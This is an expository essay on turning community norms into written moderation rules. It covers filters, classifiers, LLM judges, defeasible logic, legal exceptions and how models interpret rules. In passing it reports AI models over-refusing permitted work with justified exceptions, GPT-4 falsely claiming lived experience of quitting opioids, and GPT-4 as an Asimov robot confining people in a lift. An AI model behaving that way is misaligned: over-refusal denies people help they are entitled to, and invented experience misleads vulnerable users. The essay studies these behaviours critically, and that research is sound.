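Examples can clarify parts of a rule that definitions can't. They are most useful in pairs that differ in one fact, such as "The boiler doesn't work" (remove) and "The boiler clicks three times and goes out" (keep), because the contrast shows members which fact matters. *SoK* (2022), a review of content moderation on social media, found that YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, Instagram and Twitter gave the most examples in their guidelines, and that only YouTube included pictures or videos. Examples can still leave gaps. Twitch gave many examples of misinformation, but its guidelines didn't mention posts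 that challenge the integrity of an election.

Under draft 3 the ceiling post stays up, because the photograph shows the object and the crack is a symptom. This follows from the moderators' choice to let photographs supply the symptom. Anyone on the team who still wants to require the age of the house should object before the rule is posted.

A draft that gets six old posts right has proved little, since the moderators wrote it with those posts in front of them. So they each judge twenty new posts without looking at the draft, settle any differences, and then apply it. It fails on three:

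- "My washing machine makes a grinding noise. Why?" The draft allows this post, but the moderators would remove it because nobody can diagnose the fault without knowing the model.
- "How do I bleed a radiator?" The draft allows this one too, but the moderators would remove it because a guide at the top of the forum explains how.
- "Strong smell of gas, what do I do?" This names no object or job, so the draft excludes it. The moderators would certainly keep it and tell the member to get out and call the emergency line.

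The first post shows that the draft lacks an element, so the moderators add that questions about an appliance must give its make and model. The radiator post shows that they had named only part of the purpose. They also use "low-effort" for questions whose answers the author could easily have looked up. That is a separate norm and should have its own rule. The post about gas needs an exception.

The revised draft needs to be tested on another set of fresh posts, because the twenty have now shaped it too. If it is wrong about one post in ten, the chance that it gets through $n$ fresh posts without a mistake is $0.9^n$, or 12% for twenty posts and about 4% for thirty. Passing a small test is therefore only weak evidence that a rule is good, though failing one can show that it is bad.

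Real teams seldom follow such an orderly process. According to the interview studies that *Venire* reviews, moderators usually set policy together, though some ask members for their views or defer to a head moderator. At least one new moderator was given no policy except to "do whatever you feel makes the [community] better".

Repeated revision also makes rules longer. Muralidharan and colleagues found that a Mastodon server with ten times as many users had, on average, 34% more rules and 53% more words in its rules. The text also scored about 8 points lower on a 100-point scale of reading ease. They compared servers at one time and did not track how any server's rules changed, but the pattern is what one would expect if moderators add a clause after each awkward case.

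### Keyword and pattern filters

A filter is the extreme form of a written rule because it leaves nothing to interpret. Reddit moderators write conditions for AutoModerator in a configuration file. A condition can check the words in a comment, the length of a post, the site it links to or the age of the author's account. AutoModerator can remove whatever matches or hold it for a moderator to review. Many conditions are regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters. For instance, `\?\s*$` matches any title that ends in a question mark, with or without spaces after it.

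*Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) evaluates a Reddit feature that checks a post against moderators' conditions before the member can submit it. According to the paper, regular expressions can very easily enforce a rule like "all posts must end with a question mark", but they can't enforce "be kind" or "only post pictures of cats".

Filters are reliable when matching characters is enough to decide a case, as with a missing tag, a link to a banned shop or an exact copy of a known spam message. The repair forum could use one for part of its new rule. If a post contains "boiler" or "washing machine" but no digit, the filter could show the author a reminder to add the model number. The reminder would sometimes be unnecessary, since a model may have a name instead of a number, but that does less harm than wrongly removing a post.

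Civility is much harder to filter. Suppose the forum removes every comment containing the word "idiot". The filter catches "You're an idiot." It also removes "I felt like an idiot when I found the tap was off", where the writer is insulting only themselves, and "My plumber called me an idiot for using tape here. Was he right?", which quotes an insult to ask a sensible question. It misses "Lovely work, did you do it with your eyes shut?", which is rude only because it is ironic and contains no offensive words.

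These failures all happen because whether a word is an insult depends on who says it, about whom and in what spirit, and the pattern contains none of this. Moderators can patch the filter by allowing comments that begin "I felt like an idiot", but then "I felt like an idiot for listening to an idiot like you" gets through. Each further patch covers only the phrasing that somebody thought of, and a member who wants to be rude can type "id1ot".

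### Recovering criteria from past removals

Moderators who have never written down their criteria may have left a record of them in thousands of removals, which is where Kim and colleagues looked for them. The removed comments date from May 2016 to March 2017 and come from 100 of the largest subreddits. They needed a classifier that could score a short phrase as well as a whole comment, and they built it in this way:

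1. Cut a random stretch of words, $t_1$, out of a comment, and call the remainder $t_2$.
2. Have BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, score each piece without seeing the other. A positive score $s(t)$ counts towards removal and a negative one against it.
3. Add the two scores and turn the sum into a probability. With only two outcomes, their formula comes to

$$P(\text{removed}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(t_1) + s(t_2))}}.$$

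4. Adjust the model until these probabilities fit what the moderators did.
5. Feed in a phrase alone, so that $s(t)$ replaces the sum.

If "a stupid" scores 2.0 in the comment "You asked a stupid question" and the rest scores −0.5, the whole comment has a removal probability of 0.82, and the phrase alone has a probability of 0.88. Kim and colleagues did this for phrases of one to nine words and produced a large table with a row for each phrase and a column for each subreddit.

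They then checked whether short phrases predict removals, using 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits. A BERT classifier that read each comment whole reached an average F1 of 0.81. Scores averaged over three-word phrases reached 0.69, barely above the 0.67 that a program would get by flagging every comment when half are removals. The phrase scores did better at ranking. Given one removed comment and one that stayed up, they put the removed comment higher about 83% of the time, compared with 90% for the BERT classifier. Lists of phrases therefore capture a good deal of what moderators do, but a forum could not safely remove comments based on them.

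The official rules captured less, and giving them to ChatGPT did not raise its average F1, which was 0.70 when it knew only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when it also had the rules. Kim and colleagues suggest that most violations are things like incivility and spam, which ChatGPT already recognised, and that the criteria behind more specific rules often can't be inferred from their text. The rules helped in some subreddits. On r/fantasyfootball they raised F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, but the classifier trained on that forum's removals reached 0.82. Some of this gap may reflect the limits of ChatGPT rather than of the rules.

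Communities that share a stated norm enforce it differently. "Holy shit" had a removal score of 0.51 on r/politics and 0.84 on r/history. On r/Games, place names such as "Utah" scored far above their average elsewhere, apparently because the moderators were unusually strict about off-topic comments, which many other subreddits also forbid.

To compare how forums treat personal attacks, Kim and colleagues grouped phrases whose scores rose and fell together across subreddits. Direct insults to someone's intelligence averaged 0.84. Intrusive advice, with phrases like "let it go", averaged 0.57, but in one subreddit it scored much lower than other kinds of attack. The researchers think advice forums may welcome comments that would be presumptuous elsewhere. This is plausible, although the groups were only loosely separated and a language model named them.

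Copying such a table straight into AutoModerator would be a mistake. A high score shows that a phrase was associated with removal, but somebody still has to work out why before writing a rule. Kim and colleagues had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticising anyone. Of 60 subreddit classifiers, 16 flagged all 50. Moderators had often removed complaints about moderators, and the classifiers had apparently learned to react to the word "mod". The artificial comments may also have been flagged because they differed from the real ones used for training.

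### Unwritten norms as checks for a language model

A team can also turn unwritten norms into instructions that a language model uses to judge whether a text meets them. Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Follow the Rules (or Not)* for five subreddits where people seek help recovering from opioid use. They wanted to know whether GPT-4's answers to members' questions would respect the communities' norms.

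The researchers first reduced the forums' 42 written rules to six norms on replies, such as respecting anonymity. To find unwritten norms, they chose 50 old posts and compared the highest- and lowest-rated suitable replies to each. Two coders noted why members might have preferred one reply to the other, and a third, an expert in substance use, checked their lists. A review of 61 research articles added more norms, including "avoid information overload" and "validate, affirm, normalize".

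Mittal and colleagues then wrote a separate prompt for each of 21 norms for Meta's Llama-3 model. Each prompt defined the norm, gave examples of replies that met or failed it where needed, and asked for a 1 or a 0 with a reason. This closely follows the moderators' procedure on the repair forum, except that a model reads the replies. People labelled 50 of GPT-4's replies for each norm to check Llama-3's scores.

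F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95, but more exact norms did not always score higher. The judge scored 0.95 on "instill hope" and lowest, 0.70, on "cite sources", which looks far easier to observe. The small sample size of 50 may explain part of this. The judge found citations in only about 5% of GPT-4's replies, so a random sample of 50 would include two or three replies with citations.

The judge's errors are more informative than its scores, because many came from treating a surface feature as the norm itself:

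- It counted long replies as information overload even when the person had asked for the detail.
- It took any mention of a dose as medical instruction, including a reply that merely repeated the dose the person had given.
- It read "I completely understand your frustration" as a claim to have lived through the same thing.
- It missed a sentence of sympathy at the start of a reply that went on to other matters.

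This judge made much the same mistakes as a word filter, although it had a definition and could read the whole reply. Llama-3 is an old model by now, and newer ones may avoid some of these mistakes. But the prompts caused some of the problems. The norm "use coded language" was about using insiders' terms, and under its prompt a reply conformed if it used any term such as "WD" (withdrawal), "clean" or "addict". The experts considered some of those words stigmatising when they came from an AI model. Another norm on the same list was to combat stigma, so a reply could pass the first check by using a word that broke the second norm.

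### Do people apply written guidelines consistently?

Human readers have trouble with written rules too. In *Does the Community Understand the Community Guidelines?*, Quint, Theocharis and colleagues (2026) had people in a laboratory judge whether posts violated the guidelines of ten social media platforms. Participants disagreed with one another in how they read the guidelines, and they disagreed more for platforms with longer documents. An announcement for a 2024 talk on the project's early results put the sample at 337. Quint and colleagues had tracked how participants browsed the guidelines, and platforms whose guidelines took more clicks to read also tended to produce less consistent answers.

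At that stage, the researchers thought shorter, friendlier guidelines might help. They tested part of this idea in a second, preregistered experiment by shortening Meta's guidelines without simplifying the rules. Participants disagreed as much as before about what Meta moderates.

Length may therefore result from the difficulty rather than cause it. A platform that draws many distinctions needs many words to state them, and a reader of the shorter version still has to apply every distinction. On the repair forum, "object or job, plus symptom or task" is much shorter than draft 3 but no easier to apply to a blurred photograph. Quint and colleagues recommend clearer guidance built around examples, but the second experiment tested length, so it gives no direct evidence that examples would work better.

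### What conversion loses, and the case for writing rules anyway

A reply can pass a written test without serving the purpose of the norm behind it. Members of the recovery forums value replies from people who have been through the same thing, so Mittal and colleagues included "share lived experience" as a norm. GPT-4 invented such experience, writing "I have been through the process of quitting subs myself" to a person frustrated with Suboxone, a treatment for opioid dependence. The reply fits the norm's description, which was written on the assumption that a human would be speaking. The experts who reviewed the replies warned that such claims could lead people to trust invented advice about doses.

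The repair forum's loss is less serious. "No low-effort posts" is an appeal to respect volunteers' time, while the new rule requires only an object, a symptom and a model number. A member can supply all three and still ignore every answer. If the moderators print the purpose above the rule, they keep some of the original appeal for respect and help readers decide doubtful cases, but they also give members a second text to argue about.

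The main argument for written rules is that people can read them beforehand. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing (2023)*, a study of how Reddit moderators deal with AI-generated content, points out that members and moderators may disagree about whether such content is acceptable, so well-meaning members may unknowingly break a norm.

Experimental evidence suggests that telling people the rules helps. CivilServant's *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* describes a 29-day trial on r/science, which had 13.5 million subscribers in September 2016. Software posted the rules at the top of some discussions but not others, and the moderators changed their own display so that they couldn't tell which discussions had them. The trial covered 2,190 posts and 18,264 comments by newcomers. According to MIT Media Lab's *CivilServant*, posting the rules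 prevented problems and increased engagement. The trial compared posting rules with not posting them, so it doesn't show whether an exact rule works better than a vague one.

*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites earlier research in which users were more likely to accept moderation decisions, and to consider them fair, when the guidelines were easy to notice. European law now requires platforms' terms to be clear. Fasel and Weerts (2024) explain in *Can Facebook's community standards keep up with legal certainty?* that Article 14 of the EU's Digital Services Act aims to impose requirements on the language of these terms, based on the principle of legal certainty.

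A written rule also gives a member something definite to dispute. If a moderator removes the washing-machine post under the old standard, the author can only reply that the post took some effort. Under the revised rule, the author can point out that the model number is on the label in the second photograph, and the moderator can look and admit the mistake. A member can also use the rule's stated purpose to argue that the rule is badly written. Members can make these arguments even when a rule fits its purpose imperfectly, as long as moderators are willing to listen.

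None of this helps the member who smells gas, because they won't read the rules before posting and a successful appeal the next morning comes too late. The rule has to allow the post from the start.

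## Exceptions written into the rules

The repair forum's moderators can keep the post about the smell of gas by adding an exception: "We remove low-effort posts, unless the post reports an emergency." Members will understand this at once, but a program also needs instructions for when nobody has established whether a post reports an emergency. If the program must first prove that there is no emergency, it can remove almost nothing, because whoever wrote "it broke" didn't say whether there was one.

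### Default logic

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed rules that let a reasoner assume something as long as nothing known contradicts it. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist, had already listed exceptions as one kind of default in an earlier survey, *On Reasoning by Default*. In his notation the forum's rule is

$$\frac{\text{LowEffort}(x) \;:\; \text{Remove}(x) \wedge \neg\text{Emergency}(x)}{\text{Remove}(x)}$$

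The part before the colon must be known, the part after it only has to be consistent with what is known, and the part under the line is the conclusion. For "it broke", nothing contradicts the assumption that there is no emergency, so the program removes the post. If the author then adds that the broken thing is a gas valve and the kitchen smells, the assumption fails and the program withdraws its conclusion. In ordinary logic, whatever follows from some premises still follows when more are added. Logicians call reasoning that can lose conclusions non-monotonic.

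The notation also determines what happens when a member doesn't mention the danger. Under this default, the post is removed. That is reasonable for most short posts, but frightened people often write very little and may leave the danger out.

If the moderators instead write two separate defaults, one for removing low-effort posts and one for keeping emergency posts, the gas post satisfies both conditions, and whichever default the program applies first blocks the other. The logic then yields two complete sets of conclusions, called extensions, with the post removed in one and kept in the other. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in every extension, so it reaches no verdict. A credulous reasoner accepts what holds in at least one, so it can defend either verdict. The moderators still have to specify which rule takes priority.

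### Defeasible logic, with and without a priority

Defeasible logic has a place for that information. According to *A flexible framework for defeasible logics*, the philosopher and logician Donald Nute introduced this family of systems. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, describe a standard version with five ingredients, given here with examples from the forum:

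- A fact is an indisputable statement, such as "this post reports a smell of gas".
- A strict rule (→) allows no exceptions. Whatever reports a smell of gas reports an emergency.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless contrary evidence of at least equal strength turns up. Low-effort posts normally go.
- A defeater (⇝) can block a conclusion but can't establish one. If a post's photograph failed to load, that is a reason to hold back from removing it, though no proof that it should stay.
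- A superiority relation (>) records which of two conflicting rules is stronger.

For the gas post, the facts are lowEffort and gasSmell, and the rules are

$$\begin{aligned}
s:&\quad \text{gasSmell} \rightarrow \text{emergency}\\
r_1:&\quad \text{lowEffort} \Rightarrow \text{remove}\\
r_2:&\quad \text{emergency} \Rightarrow \neg\text{remove}
\end{aligned}$$

Facts and strict rules alone don't settle whether to remove the post, but a conclusion can still be defeasibly provable if it meets three conditions. First, some strict or defeasible rule with provable premises must support it. Second, facts and strict rules must not prove its opposite. Third, every rule for the opposite must either have a premise that provably fails or be overridden by a stronger rule that supports the conclusion.

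Without a priority between $r_1$ and $r_2$, the derivation runs as follows:

1. The facts give lowEffort and gasSmell, and the strict rule adds emergency.
2. The effort rule supports "remove", and no fact or strict rule proves "don't remove".
3. The emergency rule opposes removal, and no rule for removal is stronger. "Remove" fails the last test.
4. "Don't remove" has the support of the emergency rule, but the effort rule opposes it and no rule for keeping the post is stronger. It fails too.

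The logic therefore proves neither verdict. Now the moderators add $r_2 > r_1$. Step 3 is unchanged, so "remove" still can't be proved. In step 4, the emergency rule overrides the effort rule, which was the only obstacle to proving "don't remove", so that verdict becomes provable. If they had added $r_1 > r_2$ instead, the same steps would have proved "remove". The logic determines what follows from a priority, but it can't be used to decide which priority to choose.

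*Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) points out that the same method can represent exceptions to exceptions. For example, if a member writes "Smelled gas last week, all fixed now" and the moderators want to remove the post, they can add a rule that removes low-effort posts about past dangers and rank it above the emergency rule.

Each priority covers only one pair of rules. Suppose the forum also removes advertisements, and a plumber posts "Smell gas? Call Dave's Boilers." The emergency rule overrides the effort rule, but nobody has ranked it against the advertising rule, so the logic again proves neither verdict. A forum with seven rules for removal and three exceptions has up to 21 such pairs to consider. Computers can cope with far more, and Antoniou and colleagues mention a program that handles hundreds of thousands of defeasible rules. The hard part is deciding whether lowEffort and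 emergency apply to a post, which somebody had to do before the derivation could start.

### Other ways to settle a conflict or a gap

Lawyers have several ways to handle cases where two rules conflict or no rule applies, and most of them don't require ranking every pair of rules in advance.

Under one maxim, a specific rule prevails over a general one. If a forum requires a model number for all appliances but excuses those made before 1980, the second rule applies to an old boiler because it covers a narrower class. The maxim doesn't help with the gas post. Many low-effort posts report no emergency and some emergency posts are long and careful, so neither class contains the other. The maxim also doesn't help when no rule applies.

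A hierarchy ranks rules by their source or importance. The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution puts federal law above state law when they conflict, and Reddit's site-wide rules outrank a subreddit's own. A hierarchy doesn't resolve conflicts between rules on the same level.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models apply rules that nobody has ranked. Six models judged 500 exchanges between users and AI models against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Each judge was given the rules both one at a time and all together. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and the verdicts were almost always more lenient when the judge had all the rules. In one exchange,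 a model told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice but none when given the whole set, as if the other rules had created an unwritten exception.

Liao and colleagues then had a program revise the rules, and both revisions they selected had gained an explicit hierarchy and exemptions. With one revision, 18% of the exchanges went from inconsistent to consistent, meaning the verdict on the whole set now matched what the separate verdicts implied. With the other, 21% became consistent and about 4% became inconsistent. This is encouraging but limited evidence for writing priorities down. The same model revised the rules and judged by them, and a rule set with careless exemptions could produce verdicts that are consistent but wrong. A ranking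 also doesn't eliminate the problem, since the main finding still held when the researchers restored OpenAI's original hierarchy.

A presumption settles a case when the meaning of a rule remains in doubt. In American criminal law, the rule of lenity resolves that doubt in the defendant's favour. *United States v. Santos* (2008) concerned a man who ran an illegal lottery and a law against laundering the "proceeds" of crime, which could mean everything the lottery took in or only its profits. The Supreme Court chose profits, which favoured the defendant. A forum could adopt a similar presumption and leave a post up unless a rule clearly forbids it. This would cover both conflicts between rules and gaps in them, and members would know what to expect. But moderators would disagree about what "clearly" means, just as judges disagree about how much doubt it takes to trigger lenity.

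A rule system can also let a rule's purpose override its wording. Under the "golden rule", English judges may depart from the ordinary meaning of a statute to avoid an absurd result. A moderator with this power could keep the gas post without any emergency clause, because the effort rule exists to spare experts from unanswerable questions and anyone can answer this one. The power also covers cases nobody foresaw. But rules lose the predictability that Schauer valued, since even exact ones become open to argument.

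Finally, a tribunal can admit that the law gives no answer, which is the equivalent of a classifier abstaining. This finding is called *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear". In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that it could not conclude definitively whether a state may use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival is at stake. National courts rarely have this option. Under the French Civil Code, a judge can be prosecuted for refusing to decide a case on the ground that the law is silent or obscure.

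### What platform exceptions look like

Large platforms write exceptions for whole categories of speech. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published these three, among others:

| Exception | What may stay up | What a reviewer must now decide |
|---|---|---|
| Newsworthiness | A post that breaks a rule, if the public interest in seeing it outweighs the risk of harm | How much public interest outweighs how much harm |
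| Satire | Rule-breaking content that the author presents in order to mock or criticise it | Whether the author is mocking the idea or sharing it |
| Condemnation | A slur or somebody else's hateful words, repeated to condemn or report them | Whether the author has made that intention clear |

Each exception corrects a fault in the rule. Without an exception for condemnation, a ban on slurs would silence people who quote the abuse they receive. But each exception also adds a term at least as vague as those already in the rule. A reviewer can often find a slur by reading the post, but then has to judge what the author meant by it.

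In 2021 the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, considered a dispute of this kind. A Facebook user had adapted a well-known cartoon of a man sweating over which of two buttons to press. A Turkish flag covered the man's face, and the buttons carried two incompatible claims, that the Armenian genocide is a lie and that the Armenians were terrorists who deserved it. Facebook removed the cartoon as hate speech. Most of the Board read it as an attack on the Turkish government's position and held that the condemnation exception protected it, but a minority thought the user's intention was not clear enough. The Board also told Facebook to publish its satire exception, which the company had not disclosed to users.

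### Does every exception need another?

These clauses are open to a regress argument. A rule stated in general terms will give doubtful or plainly wrong results in some cases, so the rule-makers add an exception. The exception is also stated in general terms, so it will have doubtful cases of its own that require a further exception, and so on. No finite list of exceptions can therefore remove all doubt. On the repair forum, for example, "unless the post reports an emergency" leaves it unclear whether water dripping slowly near a light fitting is an emergency.

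The premises are hard to deny, but they don't show that exceptions are useless. Hart drew the relevant distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he argued that canons of interpretation, the rules that tell lawyers how to read other rules, can reduce uncertainty but can't eliminate it, because they too contain general words that need interpreting.

Some invented figures show what the distinction is worth. Suppose the moderators look back over a year of low-effort posts and find 40 that they argued about because each mentioned some danger. With the emergency exception they agree on 34 of these and still argue about 6, including the drip. The exception also unsettles 4 posts that they would once have removed without discussion, whose authors had put "URGENT" above a question about paint. The total falls from 40 unclear posts to 10. If every further exception also cut the number to a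 quarter, the number left after $k$ exceptions would be

$$u_k = 40 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^k,$$

which gives 10, then 2.5, then about 0.6 posts a year. The number never reaches zero, as the regress argument predicts, but a forum has little reason to worry about one doubtful post every twenty months.

Real exceptions are unlikely to keep working that well. The first ones deal with common problems and later ones with rare problems, so each helps less than the last, but every one makes the rule longer. An exception can also make the rule less clear overall if it raises doubt about more cases than it settles, as a newsworthiness clause might. A politician's post that contains an obvious threat is a clear violation without the clause, but with it a reviewer has to weigh the threat against the public's interest in knowing that the politician made it.

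The written exception affects some decisions, which contradicts a stronger version of the argument, that outcomes depend only on judgment. A new moderator who reads "unless the post reports an emergency" will keep the gas post without knowing the forum's history, whatever happens later to the drip.

### When people think a rule may be broken

Nobody could write down every exception that people accept. The rule against jumping a queue is simple, yet most people would let a cleaner skip the line for a bathroom in order to clean it. Psychologists have studied how people recognise such cases.

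Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked 403 people about jumping queues at a deli, a bathroom, an airport and a classroom in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2022). They varied how long the queue-jumper would delay the others, how badly off that person would be after waiting, and whether jumping ahead defeated the point of having a queue. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reproduces cases from this study. In one, 88% of participants would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar order without waiting. In another, only 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skip ahead.

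An earlier study by Levine and colleagues tested how people apply a familiar rule, against interfering with other people's property, to an unfamiliar situation. A stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property without asking the neighbour, from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. The offer ranged from a hundred dollars to a million, which Hank could share with the neighbour, and in one version the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son. Only 3% of participants thought it acceptable for Hank to break all the neighbour's windows for a hundred dollars, but many accepted painting the mailbox blue for a million, especially if the neighbour got a good part of the money. Levine and colleagues explain such judgments as "virtual bargaining", in which people imagine what the parties would have agreed to if they could have negotiated.

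The third study used an invented rule, a summer camp's ban on "cannonball" jumps into the pool. Some of the 149 participants read that the ban was meant to keep splashes off the children's art, and others that it was meant to limit noise. When the purpose was to limit noise, 70% would let a child jump in to escape a bee. When it was to protect the art, 32% would still excuse a child whose jumps were quiet but made a big splash. Participants were far from unanimous in both cases, so a moderator who added an exception for either one would be settling a disagreement among the members as well as recording their views.

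Jin and colleagues combined the three studies into MoralExceptQA, a test of 148 short cases in which a language model had to predict whether most people would allow a breach of the rule. The results are now mainly of historical interest. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, scored an F1 of 54 out of 100, compared with 49 for random answers, and nearly all its errors came from sticking to the rule. Its score rose to 64 when it first answered a series of questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose from the breach. But its answers on whether an action fitted the rule's purpose were worse than chance, and a judge has to decide that same question when applying a purpose override.

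### Newer models and justified exceptions

Models that reason far better than InstructGPT can still be too strict. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 Americans and 13 models from 2024 and 2025 the same ten situations. Each involved a breach of a policy, at one of six levels of severity. In one, a shop accepts returns only of shirts in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Most people (73%) would accept the return, while the models usually refused. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all 60 combinations of situation and severity. Google's Gemini models were the most flexible, but they still refused more often than people did in 48.

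In another situation, a friend asks for flour for a birthday cake and says not to pay more than $10. If it cost $10.01, 92% of people would buy it. One model, told to reason from virtue ethics, declined because paying the extra cent would be "a minor breach of integrity". The limit was exact, but people added an exception for trivial amounts. Since "trivial" has no sharp boundary, even an exactly worded rule can have borderline cases in practice.

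Training models on people's answers brought their decisions closer to people's. Before training, GPT-4o's refusal rates differed from the human ones by 43 percentage points on average. Training on 303 bare yes-or-no answers per situation reduced this to 29 points, and training on only 50 answers with explanations reduced it to 16. Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, ended up slightly closer to people after training on bare answers than after training on answers with explanations. The models trained with explanations also moved closer to people in situations they had not been trained on. These figures only measure how closely the models matched the participants, who were laypeople and lost nothing by being generous. The owner of the shirt shop might prefer a stricter agent.

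These results are compatible with the leniency that Liao and colleagues found. They compared one rule with many, and had no human verdicts to show which setting was more accurate. A model can be too rigid with a single policy and still miss breaches when applying 57 rules.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models would help a person break a rule, using 1,290 generated requests and 18 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6. The models helped with 4% of requests when the rule was sound and the person had no good reason to break it. They helped with 23% when the rule was valid but the person had a compelling reason to break it, such as an emergency or a conscientious objection. The remaining requests involved unjust rules, unfair enforcement or authorities with no right to make the rule.

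When there was a good reason to break the rule, the models discussed that reason 57% of the time but gave usable help only 25% of the time. Recognising an exception and acting on it seem to be separate abilities, although human reviewers found that the grading model too often credited responses with discussing the reason. Models that helped more often did not necessarily have better judgment. Grok 4 helped in 58% of the cases with a good reason, but also in 34% of those without one.

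Some of the refusals may have been sensible. In more than half of the cases with a good reason, an automated check flagged the information needed as potentially dangerous in other hands, and a model can't verify a stranger's story. But the models declined about 60% of the requests that the check marked as safe. Pattison and colleagues had also screened out any case in which a reasonable person might defend the rule, so the failures occurred where the exception should have been easiest to see.

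## Measuring and reducing disagreement about what a rule means

Moderators can test whether rewording a rule made it clearer by having several people separately apply it to the same posts and comparing their verdicts. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) quantified the disagreement among such verdicts and then tried to reduce it. They worked with rules for AI models, where another model usually applies the rule.

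Their main concern was Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. A model criticises and revises its own answers using a randomly chosen written principle. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle, and those choices guide the rest of the training. If the principle is "minimize harm", one judge may count only physical harm while another also counts reputational harm. The final model would then learn a mixture of the two readings that nobody chose.

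A single model can also interpret a rule in an odd way. He and colleagues gave GPT-4 the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. GPT-4 played a robot that runs a lift in a city locked down because of a deadly virus. It shut a couple inside to protect them and was still keeping the doors closed sixteen hours into the scenario, when one of them was crying.

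### Entropy across a set of interpreters

In this framework an interpreter is a judge who reads the rules with a particular strategy, such as sticking to dictionary meanings. Let $s$ be a scenario, $C$ the rules and $T$ a strategy, so that the interpreter's verdict is $J(s, T(C))$. A strategy counts as reasonable if it relies on the text of the rules, has some legal or practical basis, and reasons without contradicting itself. If $P(y)$ is the share of reasonable interpreters who return the verdict $y$, their disagreement is the Shannon entropy of those shares:

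$$D_C(s) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y).$$

Suppose twelve interpreters each say whether a response complies with a rule:

| Split | Calculation | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 12–0 | everyone agrees | 0 |
| 11–1 | 0.115 + 0.299 | 0.41 |
| 9–3 | 0.311 + 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 6–6 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 |

One dissenter raises the entropy from 0 to 0.41, but going from three to six adds only 0.19. An average over many scenarios is therefore sensitive to lone dissenters.

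The interpreters play much the same role as the admissible sharpenings in supervaluationism. The three sharpenings of "low-effort" split two to one on the ceiling post, which gives an entropy of 0.92. Under supervaluationism the post is simply undetermined, while entropy also measures how divided the sharpenings are. But entropy is the same whether eleven interpreters vote to remove a post or eleven vote to keep it. It also doesn't show why they are divided, since a vague word, an ambiguous one and a careless judge can all produce a 9–3 split.

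### Five models and 56 rules

For their first experiment, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude, published in 2023. Five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) judged whether responses in 1,000 conversations complied with each rule. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of exchanges between the public and ChatGPT.

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most about a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. It divided them in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81 bits. Five judges can split 4–1 (0.72 bits) or 3–2 (0.97 bits), so these figures imply a 3–2 split in roughly half of the conversations. A rule about respecting freedom of thought,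 expression and religion divided the models in only 21%.

Some of this disagreement may come from how He and colleagues adapted the rules. The original principles told a model to choose the better of two responses, such as the one that does more to encourage equality. The researchers turned each principle into a requirement on a single response. A judge can usually say which of two answers better supports equality, or call it a tie. But to decide whether a soup recipe "clearly recognizes" a right to equality, a judge must first decide whether a response that doesn't mention equality breaks the rule.

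The researchers also tested how the models read rules when given no instructions on interpretation. They used conversations where a narrow, literal reading and a broad, purpose-based one led to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict each model gave. All five models favoured the broad reading on average, especially for a rule about minimising existential risks, but most favoured the narrow reading of a rule against offending non-Western cultural traditions. Leaving out instructions on interpretation therefore doesn't make a judge neutral, and a developer who switches judge models may change what a rule requires even if its wording stays the same.

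### Canons of interpretation as prompts

Courts limit this freedom with canons of interpretation. He and colleagues wrote twelve strategies as prompts, based on *Reading Law* (2012) by the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner. The "narrow" and "broad" prompts correspond to the old choice between following a rule's text and following its purpose. The other ten are more specific. Under "negative implication", a judge treats whatever a list leaves out as excluded. Under "surplus meaning", the judge must read every word as adding something, and under "harmonization", the judge must read the parts of a rule as compatible.

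The five models then judged 5,000 conversations against the five rules that had divided them most, first without a strategy and then with each of the twelve. The average entropies were:

| The response must ... | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) |
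| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 (negative implication) |
| minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 (broad or harmonization) |
| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 (harmonization) |

Naming a strategy usually lowered entropy, but how much depended heavily on the rule. The broad reading cut disagreement about assumptions by a third but did not reduce disagreement about the rule on human control.

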